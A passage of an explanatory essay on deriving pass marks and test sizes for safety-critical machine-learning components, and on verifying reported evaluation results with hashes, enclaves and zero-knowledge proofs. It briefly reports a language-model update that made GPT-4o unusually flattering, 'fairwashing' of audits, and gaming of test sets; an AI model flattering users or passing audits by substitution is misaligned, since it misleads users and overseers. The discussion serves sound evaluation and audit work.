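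The argument from construction is weak because the construction assumes that misses are independent. Pai adds that random misses lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, and concludes that the requirements describe the tolerable worst case. But clustered misses are worse than random ones. A network can meet the 10% requirement on a perfectly representative set of images and still miss 500 times as many signs as the limit allows.

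The argument about verification is much better. Pai's requirements still include the original limit of 2 in 10,000 for the component. If engineers test the component on whole approaches to signs and it meets that limit, the pattern of misses no longer matters, because the test result already reflects it.

Meeting the 10% figure is neither sufficient, as the table shows, nor strictly necessary. A network that missed exactly three images in every twelve would have a miss rate of 25% but never fail to confirm a sign. The figure is a useful goal for the people who train the network, but the decision to deploy should depend on the rate of missed signs. Measuring that rate takes a lot of data, because twelve correlated images of one approach count as one trial, whereas Pai's estimate of about 26,000 test samples assumes that the samples are independent.

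Pai also limits the proportion of misses within a set of twelve to 18.7%, the binomial average plus one standard deviation. This looks like a safeguard against clusters, but it can't be a limit on every set, because three misses in twelve exceed it and a network with independent misses at 10% would have three or more in about 11% of sets. A limit on the number of consecutive misses would be easier to interpret and to test.

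### Acceptance criteria and validation targets on the road

Carmakers face the same problem under ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a vehicle's functions are not good enough, even though nothing has broken. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that the standard requires an acceptance criterion for each safety goal, a number that defines acceptable safety. It also requires validation targets, which are values that tests must reach to support the claim that the system meets the criterion. Burton writes the acceptance criterion as a conditional probability:

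Pr(the output satisfies the guarantee | the input satisfies the assumptions) ≥ AC.

For the sign detector, the guarantee could be that the component confirms the sign, the assumptions could include a working camera, and the acceptance criterion (AC) would be 0.9998. One acceptance criterion may need several validation targets, which here might be a detection rate of 90% per image, no run of more than six misses, and the same results in low sun as in cloud. Burton explicitly includes limits on successive errors and on how errors are distributed across different kinds of input, patterns that an average rate would not reveal.

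*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) tries to connect the safety of a whole vehicle to the performance of its components. It criticises an earlier template for safety arguments that included a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that an object detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images. The template did not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

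Their own method treats the acceptable rate of crashes caused by perception errors as a budget. Engineers divide it among dangerous situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and keep a share for situations nobody has listed. For each situation,

crash rate = exposure × rate of dangerous error sequences × chance that such a sequence ends in a crash.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the budget for left turns is one crash in 10 million drives and that one drive in 100 includes such a turn. Suppose also that a turn becomes dangerous when the detector misses the oncoming car in five frames in a row. If engineers cautiously assume that every such sequence ends in a crash, it may occur in at most one turn in 100,000. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 10% per frame just meets this limit, because 0.1^5 is one in 100,000. If the car's surface causes the misses, so that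 a car missed in one frame is missed in all five, the permitted miss rate is one in 100,000, and the same budget gives a pass mark 10,000 times stricter.

Salay and colleagues use different formulas to link frames to sequences, depending on what caused the errors. They treat location errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not those caused by a car's reflective surface. Even errors caused by rain may not be independent, since a drop on the lens can stay there for many frames. But separating the causes is better than using one average for all conditions. The method also counts only dangerous errors, so a detector does not fail for missing a parked car far away.

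*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies this template to a stopped car ahead. The tracking software loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the detector missed the car in 10% of frames, independently each time, the probability of missing it in any given 14 frames would be one in 100 trillion. That number isn't credible for a real detector on the road, because a single badly lit or oddly shaped car could cause all 14 misses.

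### People, existing systems and last year's score

Most teams do not derive their pass marks in this way. Pai found that published work on pedestrian detection gives example values with little explanation of how they follow from safety objectives. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for a system's risk criteria: an existing system, existing standards, and the views of stakeholders such as experts and users. These can supply the target for the system, but someone still has to translate it into a pass mark for the model.

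Pass marks in medicine often come from comparison with people. For a system that screens X-rays for cancer, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting acceptable rates of true and false positives according to how well human experts perform and how closely a clinician checks the output. The argument for this comparison is that patients already accept the experts' error rate, so a system that does no worse adds no risk. This holds only if the system does the same job on the same kind of patients, because a model that matches radiologists on clear images may still do worse on difficult ones.

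Whether a model passes or fails a human baseline could also depend on how the correct answers are decided. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues of a model that reads images of the eye. The researchers first took the majority vote of three retinal specialists as correct, then had the same specialists settle their disagreements. The model's errors fell by 30% with the new labels.

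A human baseline makes most sense when the system replaces the person. The sign detector is there to catch the signs that pilots miss, so matching the pilots would be the wrong target. A detector as good as a pilot adds little if low sun makes both miss the same signs. A detector that is worse overall could still prevent many incursions if it fails in different conditions from the pilots.

An existing system can be a better baseline than a person because it often has a service record. Hawkins and colleagues note that the threshold may be above or below the existing system's current performance. A lower threshold could be reasonable if the new system has a safeguard that the old one lacked. But anyone who makes this comparison is assuming that the old system was acceptable, and should check that it was.

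Standards save each team from having to decide again what limit is acceptable, and they make it harder for a company to choose a limit that suits it. The aviation limits are themselves based on past performance, since the Concorde calculation started from the accident rate at the time. Their long record is a good reason to use them as targets for the whole system, but it is not evidence that a learned component meets them.

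Negotiation is justified because acceptable risk is partly a value judgement, and the people who bear the risk should have a say in it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that society has often left such judgements to an accountable driver or doctor, who never had to state a threshold. A machine's designers must choose one in advance. Stakeholders can sensibly debate how many missed warnings are tolerable, but they have no good way to judge whether the network should find 90% or 93% of signs in single images. A team should therefore negotiate the tolerable number of missed warnings and calculate the required detection rate from it.

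Last year's score is the easiest pass mark to obtain, and it helps show when an update has made a model worse. It justifies deployment only if last year's model was acceptable and the score measures what matters. Suppose last year's network found the sign in 93% of images, with independent misses, and this year's finds it in 95% but misses every image of the signs in low sun. The new network beats the old score, but the component now misses one sign in 20, up from about one in 200,000.

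## How many test results are enough?

A thousand approaches to No Entry signs are too few to show whether a sign-detection component meets a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. Suppose engineers taxi past 1,000 signs and the component confirms every one. A component that misses 10 in 10,000, five times the limit, would also confirm all 1,000 signs 37% of the time.

### A run without failures

Let p be the probability that the component misses a sign, and let the approaches be independent of each other. The probability of n approaches without a miss is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, engineers set this probability to 5%:

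(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 clean approaches, the bound is 30 in 10,000, or 15 times the limit. Lowering it to the limit of 2 in 10,000 takes 3/0.0002 = 15,000 clean approaches, or 7,500 flights if each flight has two signs, as Pai assumes. For 99% confidence, the engineers would need about 23,000 clean approaches.

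The 95% means that a component whose rate is at or above the limit would pass this test at most one time in 20. The probability that this particular component is below the limit can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the test.

A clean run is hard to achieve even for a good component. A component that misses 0.5 signs in 10,000, a quarter of the limit, has only a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a miss.

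### When some trials fail

Engineers can make the test fairer by allowing a few misses and running it for longer. They look for the p at which k or fewer misses in n approaches would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

For rare failures, the bound is about 4.7/n after one miss, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

| Misses allowed | Approaches needed to show a rate below 2 in 10,000 | Chance that a component with a rate of 0.5 in 10,000 passes |
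|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% |

The team has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 15,000 approaches, sees one miss and then extends the test to 23,700, a component exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

The team also cannot repair the fault and carry on counting. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. After a repair, only a long run without failures restores confidence. They wrote about ordinary software, but the warning applies even more to a neural network, because retraining it on one missed sign may change its answers for all the others.

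Finding and fixing faults also brings smaller gains as software improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures that the system had reached by its 40th failure, and 70 times the average it had reached by its 130th.

### Pai's 26,393 images

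Pai also calculates a sample size, but for the network's miss rate on single images. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

Pr(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²), so n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) is enough.

Here ε is the tolerance and δ is the probability the engineers accept of exceeding it. The network may miss 10% of the test images, and the component would reach its limit at about 12.4%. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the tolerance and sets δ to 0.001. The engineers divide ln(2/0.001), which is about 7.6, by 2 × 0.012², which is 0.000288, and find that they need at least 26,393 independent images.

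Pai acknowledges that this number is pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any bounded quantity, whatever its distribution, so it has to allow for the worst case, a network that misses half of all images. Hit-or-miss results vary most at that miss rate and much less at 10%. The inequality is also somewhat loose even in its worst case. An exact binomial calculation that assumes hit-or-miss results and a miss rate near 10% needs only about 7,000 images for the same tolerance and δ.

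The engineers need even fewer images if they only want to show that the miss rate is below 12.4%. A network that misses 180 of 1,800 independent images passes a one-sided binomial test at the same 0.001 level, because a network with a true miss rate of 12.4% would miss 180 or fewer in less than one in 1,000 such tests.

The choice of 0.001 is also questionable. Pai sets δ in proportion to the order of magnitude of the safety objective. But δ is the chance that one test gives a misleading result, and the safety objective concerns how often the warning fails in service. There is no obvious reason for the two to match.

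### Failure rates too low to test

Under the rule of three, showing that failures are very rare takes a very large number of tests. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to self-driving cars. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles of driving. The table shows how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three claims with 95% confidence.

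| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

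A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, showing it would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. This is hard to dispute for deaths, but tests based on injuries or crashes need far fewer miles, and robotaxi fleets have built up crash records since 2016.

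Aviation's strictest limit, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, is even harder to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failures. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years with one aircraft, before giving even odds on the next billion.

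A prior opinion helps only if it is strong. In another of their examples, the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the developers can test for only 1,000. One prior belief that makes this test sufficient gives the software a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. Passing the test raises this to 50%, so almost all of the confidence came from the prior belief.

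Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. They cite guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability needed. The sign detector's limit of 2 in 10,000 is just within what these guidelines would let engineers assume, but the limit can be that high only because the pilots keep their own lookout.

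### Conservative Bayesian inference

The calculation of 275 million miles assumes that nothing is known about a car except its mileage. Developers also have simulations, design reviews and often a simple backup system that can stop the car. One of the researchers who revisited the RAND study wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post, that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions" to support confidence in it before it drives.

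Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge. Before the test, the assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. These probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them with the test results. But few people could justify a complete prior. If an assessor chooses a convenient mathematical curve instead, its shape adds assumptions that nobody has checked. With few or no failures in the data, these assumptions can determine the answer.

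*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that the car has met our engineering goal", and the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software. Many complete priors fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

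When there have been no failures, the least favourable prior is easy to describe. It puts the 90% exactly at the goal, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10% just above the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, where an unacceptable car is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The number of clean miles needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

n = ln(19 · (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε),

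where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the goal, p is the rate to rule out, and 19 is the odds that correspond to 95%. Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as p and a goal 100 times better. The table adds the sign detector, with an invented goal of 2 missed signs per million.

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Approaches without a missed sign |
|---|---|---|
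| 10% | 476 million | 26,000 |
| 50% | 273 million | 14,900 |
| 90% | 69 million | 3,800 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A 90% prior cuts the driving required in the RAND calculation by three quarters, a 50% prior leaves it almost unchanged, and a 10% prior increases it. The last row, which follows from the formula, is a useful warning that someone who is already 95% confident that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs no road test to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe.

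If the prior is wrong, the conclusion can be badly wrong too. Suppose a company claims 90% prior confidence when its evidence justifies only 50%. After 69 million miles without a death, it reports 95% confidence when it should report only 68%. If its prior evidence justified only 10%, it should report 19%. The road test does little to expose the mistake, because a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would complete the same distance without a death 47% of the time. The method is conservative about the parts of the prior that the assessor doesn't specify, but it assumes the stated 90% is correct.

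A 90% prior is also hard to justify. One source is the record of similar projects. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which someone who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed in n projects out of n should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. Each earlier car would count as a success only if it had shown a rate of about one death per 9 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. This seems the better route, but they acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify strong enough priors.

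Once failures have occurred, the conservative calculation can require far more testing than the classical one. In one example, a company wants to show, after 43 deaths, that its cars' death rate is 20% below that of human drivers. The classical calculation requires about 5 billion miles, but the conservative one requires 79 billion, even with a 90% prior. A car that had met its goal would hardly ever cause 43 deaths in 5 billion miles, so the deaths are strong evidence against the favourable part of the prior.

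Changes to the car or its surroundings also reduce the benefit of earlier evidence. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and moves to another. If the company is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more testing. If it is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more clean miles, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The 170 million is higher than the 69 million for a fresh start because a fresh start assumes 90% confidence that the car meets the goal, whereas here the company is only 80% confident that the new city is no more dangerous than the old one. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software.

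Zhao and colleagues also warn against informal attempts at caution, because the least favourable prior depends on the question. A prior that is pessimistic about whether the failure rate is below a limit can be optimistic about the average failure rate, and vice versa.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that records lacking detail can also mislead assessors. They study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. Its log may record that it failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

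The type of failure matters because missed dangers are measured against the number of dangerous cases, and needless interventions against the number of safe ones. In one illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two missed dangers and two needless interventions. Its overall error rate is less than 1 in 10,000, but if only 100 of those decisions involved real danger, it missed 2% of the dangers.

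### Trials that repeat one another

All these calculations assume independent trials. When results come in groups that tend to succeed or fail together, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ),

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. Pai's 26,393 images would come from about 2,200 approaches of twelve images each. With a correlation of 0.5 within each approach, they are worth about 4,100 independent images. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 2,200.

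Treating each approach as one trial solves this problem but leaves others. Suppose the engineers collect their 15,000 clean approaches at one airport by passing the same 50 signs 300 times each. If misses depend mostly on the sign, because of its position or faded paint, they have tested closer to 50 cases than 15,000. With 50 cases, the rule of three gives a bound of 6%, or 300 times the limit. Testing at more airports would help, since further passes by the same signs would add little information.

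Zhao and colleagues also treat each mile as independent, which they call an approximation. According to Salako and Muhammad, researchers have since used conservative Bayesian inference to estimate how much a false assumption of independence distorts a conclusion. A team using this method still has to know which of its trials share a cause.

### Test cases in the wrong proportions

A confidence bound, like the failure rate, applies only to the mix of cases in the test, so Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of use.

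Suppose that 2% of the 15,000 clean approaches, or 300, had low sun. The upper bound on the miss rate in low sun is then 3/300, or 1%. At an airport where a fifth of all approaches have low sun, the component could miss 20 signs in 10,000 because of low sun alone, which is ten times the limit but still consistent with the test results.

If engineers know the true proportions, they can correct for this by weighting the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs in service. They can then test more in difficult conditions, which is often sensible because a thousand extra approaches in low sun may be more informative than a thousand more under cloud. They should not pool the results and report the plain average.

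Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, build a method around this weighting. It divides the operating conditions into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate count of successes and failures for each. The estimate for a situation is

(successes + 1) / (trials + 2),

which starts at one half when there are no data and moves towards the observed rate as data arrive. The method also gives an uncertainty score, 2/(trials + 2), which falls from 1 towards 0. If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, it splits the result. For example, a failure that has an 80% chance of belonging to rain and a 20% chance of belonging to dry weather adds 0.8 of a failure to one count and 0.2 to the other.

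They tested the method on a detector that finds people in photographs of roads.

| Situation | People found | Estimate | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 of 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 of 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 of 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 of 22 | 25% | 0.08 |

The pooled result looks very precise, but it greatly overstates performance in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues use this as an example of performance that looks adequate but is based on too few data, which seems too generous to the detector. If the 22 people are independent cases, an exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 8% to 45%, so the detector is almost certainly worse in fog. If many of the 22 appeared in the same few photographs, the evidence is weaker, and collecting more data is the right response.

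The starting value affects the estimate most when data are scarce. When the researchers changed it from one half to 0.1 and then 0.9, the estimate for fog moved between 22% and 28%, while the estimate for clear days stayed at 65%. With a single case, the starting value largely determines the estimate. The test photographs contained one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The method still reports a detection rate of 33%, which means little without its uncertainty score of 0.67.

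CUBICS also combines the situations into an overall figure. For people this is again 65%, but its uncertainty score is about 21 times that of the pooled estimate. Herd and colleagues present the combined figure as more honest, which it is if nobody knows how often each situation will occur in service. But if the photographs are a random sample of service conditions, the pooled estimate already has the right uncertainty for the average, and the extra uncertainty comes from how CUBICS combines the situations. The separate estimates are more useful than the overall figure because a team can act on them by collecting data in fog or by not using the detector there.

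Dividing the data by ten conditions, each with only two values, already makes 1,024 situations, and many of them would have few cases or none. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest grouping situations in a hierarchy. They also note that failures may cluster within a situation, for example around people in dark clothes at night, and that the overall figure ignores situations nobody has defined.

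### Using one test set many times

A test set loses value when a team uses it repeatedly. Suppose developers produce 20 versions of the component, all exactly at the limit, and run each through the test of 15,000 approaches. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The team would then deploy a version that passed by luck and report 95% confidence, a figure that is valid only for a single test.

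Replaying recorded approaches makes this easy, since another attempt takes almost no effort. One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned attempts. With 20 attempts, each gets 0.25%, and the clean run has to grow from 15,000 approaches to about 30,000, a modest increase for 20 attempts.

This remedy works only if the developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If they look at the signs the component missed and adjust the network until it finds them, they are training on the test set. The component could eventually confirm every recorded sign and be no better on new ones. A team should study its failures, so it needs a second set of recordings reserved for the final decision.

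### Error bars on language models

The same arithmetic applies to tests of language models, although many published scores come without a margin of error. A model that answers 80% of 500 independent questions correctly has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. If another model scores 83% on a separate set of 500 questions, the margin on the difference is about 4.8 points, so the second model may be no better.

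Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing models question by question when both answer the same questions. Suppose only the second model is right on 25 questions, only the first is right on 10, and they agree on the rest. The difference is still 3 points, but its margin of error falls to about 2.3 points because questions that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise. The difference now exceeds its margin, so the second model looks better.

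Miller also warns about related questions, such as several about the same passage of text. Accounting for these groups can more than triple the standard error. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, a test with three times the error is only as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. Asking a model the same question repeatedly reduces the noise from its random choice of words, but it adds no new questions.

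Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that the usual formula, which relies on the central limit theorem, gives margins of error that are too narrow for small tests. The problem is most obvious when a model passes or fails every item. For example, if a model gives no dangerous answers to 50 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is about 6%.

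If 300 prompts produce no failures, the bound falls to 1%. A 1% failure rate could be acceptable for factual mistakes, but people who want a dangerous answer can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. These people also choose prompts to find weaknesses, so their success rate could be far higher than the rate on a random sample.

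## Why should anyone believe a reported result?

A report that the sign detector confirmed 15,000 signs without a miss is useful only if it is true. The airline reading it did not see the tests, and the company that wrote it wants to sell the detector. The airline can doubt four things, and a safeguard against one may not help with the others.

| Doubt | How the report could mislead | What helps |
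|---|---|---|
| Did the test take place? | Someone invented the figures or changed them afterwards. | An independent tester, trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof |
| Did it use this version of the model? | The engineers retrained the network after the test. | A hash of the model |
| Did it use the stated data? | The recordings came from easier airports, or the network had trained on them. | A hash of the data, and data the developers have never seen |
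| Does the report include every result? | Nineteen earlier versions failed. | A test plan registered in advance and a log of every run |

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. The hash therefore identifies the exact file, unlike the version name that a developer types into MLTE.

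Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, use hashes to build a record of a model's accuracy:

Sign(h(model), h(test data), accuracy).

Here h is the hash function and Sign is a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone later changes 91% to 93%, the check fails. The airline can also hash the file in its own aircraft and compare the result with the hash in the record, which catches accidental mix-ups too. For the sign detector, the hash should also cover the image preparation and the confirming step, since a change to either can alter the component's results.

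If the detector's maker holds the key, the signature shows only that the maker stands by the figures. It could have signed invented ones.

Customers of a hosted language model usually don't have the model file, so they can't hash it to check whether the model has changed. They send requests to a model name, and the provider decides which version responds. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

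Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe this case and measure how much such services vary. Over two months they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, to six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind an answer. Each name, including those with a fixed date, returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. A customer therefore cannot use the fingerprint to confirm that a tested model is still in service. The variation does not show that the weights changed, because OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and new hardware or serving software might change it.

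### Testing inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The machine's owner can start a program there but is not supposed to be able to read or alter its memory. An enclave can also sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). In Laminator, the enclave runs the accuracy test and signs the record, so the signature no longer depends on the maker's honesty.

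Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the idea to a developer who will not reveal the model and an auditor who will not reveal the test questions. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. An enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement of which image it loaded and which public key belongs to the enclave.
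3. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the code and data the same way.
4. The enclave decrypts everything, computes the hashes, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. The hardware signs a record that ties the hashes to the score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks the model's hash against the log and signs each answer.

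The last step would give customers of hosted models what the fingerprints do not.

The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processor (GPU), so the team used a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU. An enclave can prove that one model was made from the other, but not that they behave alike, and here their scores differ by 7.5 points. These are reasons to doubt Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion that a provider could deploy a full model and present the audit of its compressed version as a valid approximation.

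*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) is a successor to Laminator by some of the same researchers, and it includes the GPU in the protected area. The team ran the same knowledge test on three language models, including an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B.

Anyone who relies on these records has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and trust that its signing keys are still secret. Schneier describes a 2025 attack, TEE.fail, that defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and also takes control of the operating system's kernel. After three minutes, nobody can trust the enclave. An attacker who extracts the signing key could sign a record of a test that never ran.

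Chantasantitam and colleagues leave physical attacks out of their analysis. That is reasonable if the enclave belongs to a cloud company with no stake in the result. But a developer that tests a model on its own computer has physical access, control of the operating system and a motive to cheat, so the enclave should be on someone else's premises.

Trusted hardware is also not yet routinely used to check AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied let customers use the confidential mode of Nvidia's GPUs through their APIs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that a developer could use such hardware to prove to a regulator that a safety evaluation gave a particular result, but says this use still needs research and development.

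### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate mathematically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The reader doesn't need to trust a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply a compact type of proof to model testing:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic constraints and creates one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
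2. The developer runs the model on the test data in the ordinary way and keeps the inputs and outputs.
3. For each input, the developer produces a proof that a model with a given hash gives this output.
4. The developer publishes the proofs, and anyone can check them and compute the accuracy. Alternatively, a further proof can combine them and reveal only the score.
5. A customer who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the model with the same hash produced it.

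Making the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. South and colleagues needed 3.1 seconds per image for a small network with about 20,000 parameters. The 15,000 approaches to signs contain 180,000 images, so proving them all at that speed would take six and a half days, and a practical detector would probably be much larger. Proving results for simpler models takes less time. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an earlier system that proved a decision tree's accuracy on 5,000 images in 250 seconds.

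*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to much larger language models and changes the order of events. The auditor first sets the measure and the acceptable range. The developer then commits to the weights by sending a cryptographic value that fits only those weights. The auditor chooses the test texts after that, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the network's intermediate values, and the customer checks a few random paths through them from output to input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. The check is designed to catch a provider who substitutes a model that behaves very differently, so it might miss a slightly altered one. It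 also reveals some information about the model.

### What attestation costs

| Work | Method | Model size | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues | Enclave, no GPU | Up to 14.7 million parameters | At most 0.35% more time |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Enclave, no GPU | 8 billion, compressed | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Enclave with GPU | About 4 to 8 billion | 1% to 11% more time |
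| South and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 250,000 (a small language model) | 46 minutes to prove one token, 2.7 seconds to check |
| Liang and colleagues | Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion | 131 seconds to prove one text of 512 tokens, under half a second to check |

The percentages for Laminator and PAL\*M cover only the hashing and signing, because both teams used the same work in an enclave as their baseline. Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from the protected mode itself in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Language models ran 1% to 3% slower with careful configuration and 30% to 40% slower with standard software settings. One of the models had 229 billion parameters, so size is no longer the main obstacle. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

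Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor, not the enclave. By their own prices, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running without a GPU, and later systems use one.

The 131 seconds that Liang and colleagues report is a sum of timings for separate operations, and a complete proof could take longer. Even at 131 seconds each, proofs for 1,000 texts would take 36 hours. A company could accept this speed for a test it runs once before a release, but not for every answer it sends to a customer. For large models, enclaves are currently more practical, provided that the developer does not control the hardware.

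### Independent testers and access

An aviation authority could avoid most of these techniques by asking for the sign detector's files and testing them itself. It would then need only a hash to confirm later that the aircraft carries the same files. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs are most useful when the developer will not share the model or the auditor will not share the test.

A tester's level of access matters as much as their independence. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes evidence that developers disclose, such as a model card, from experiments that auditors run with access to the system. An outside auditor who sees only documents has to trust them, while one with access can check them and test things the developers did not consider. However, custom tests make audits harder to compare.

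Benbouzid and colleagues consider outside auditors especially useful for higher-risk systems, although they cost more. Internal audits encourage developers to document their data and risks, which makes a later outside audit easier. But an internal auditor works for the organisation that wants to release the product, and an outside firm that depends on the developer for its next contract may not be much more independent.

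An honest auditor can also test the wrong model. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and gives users a biased one. Giving auditors access before release does not prevent this unless someone can check that the released model is the one they tested.

### Test data that the model has already seen

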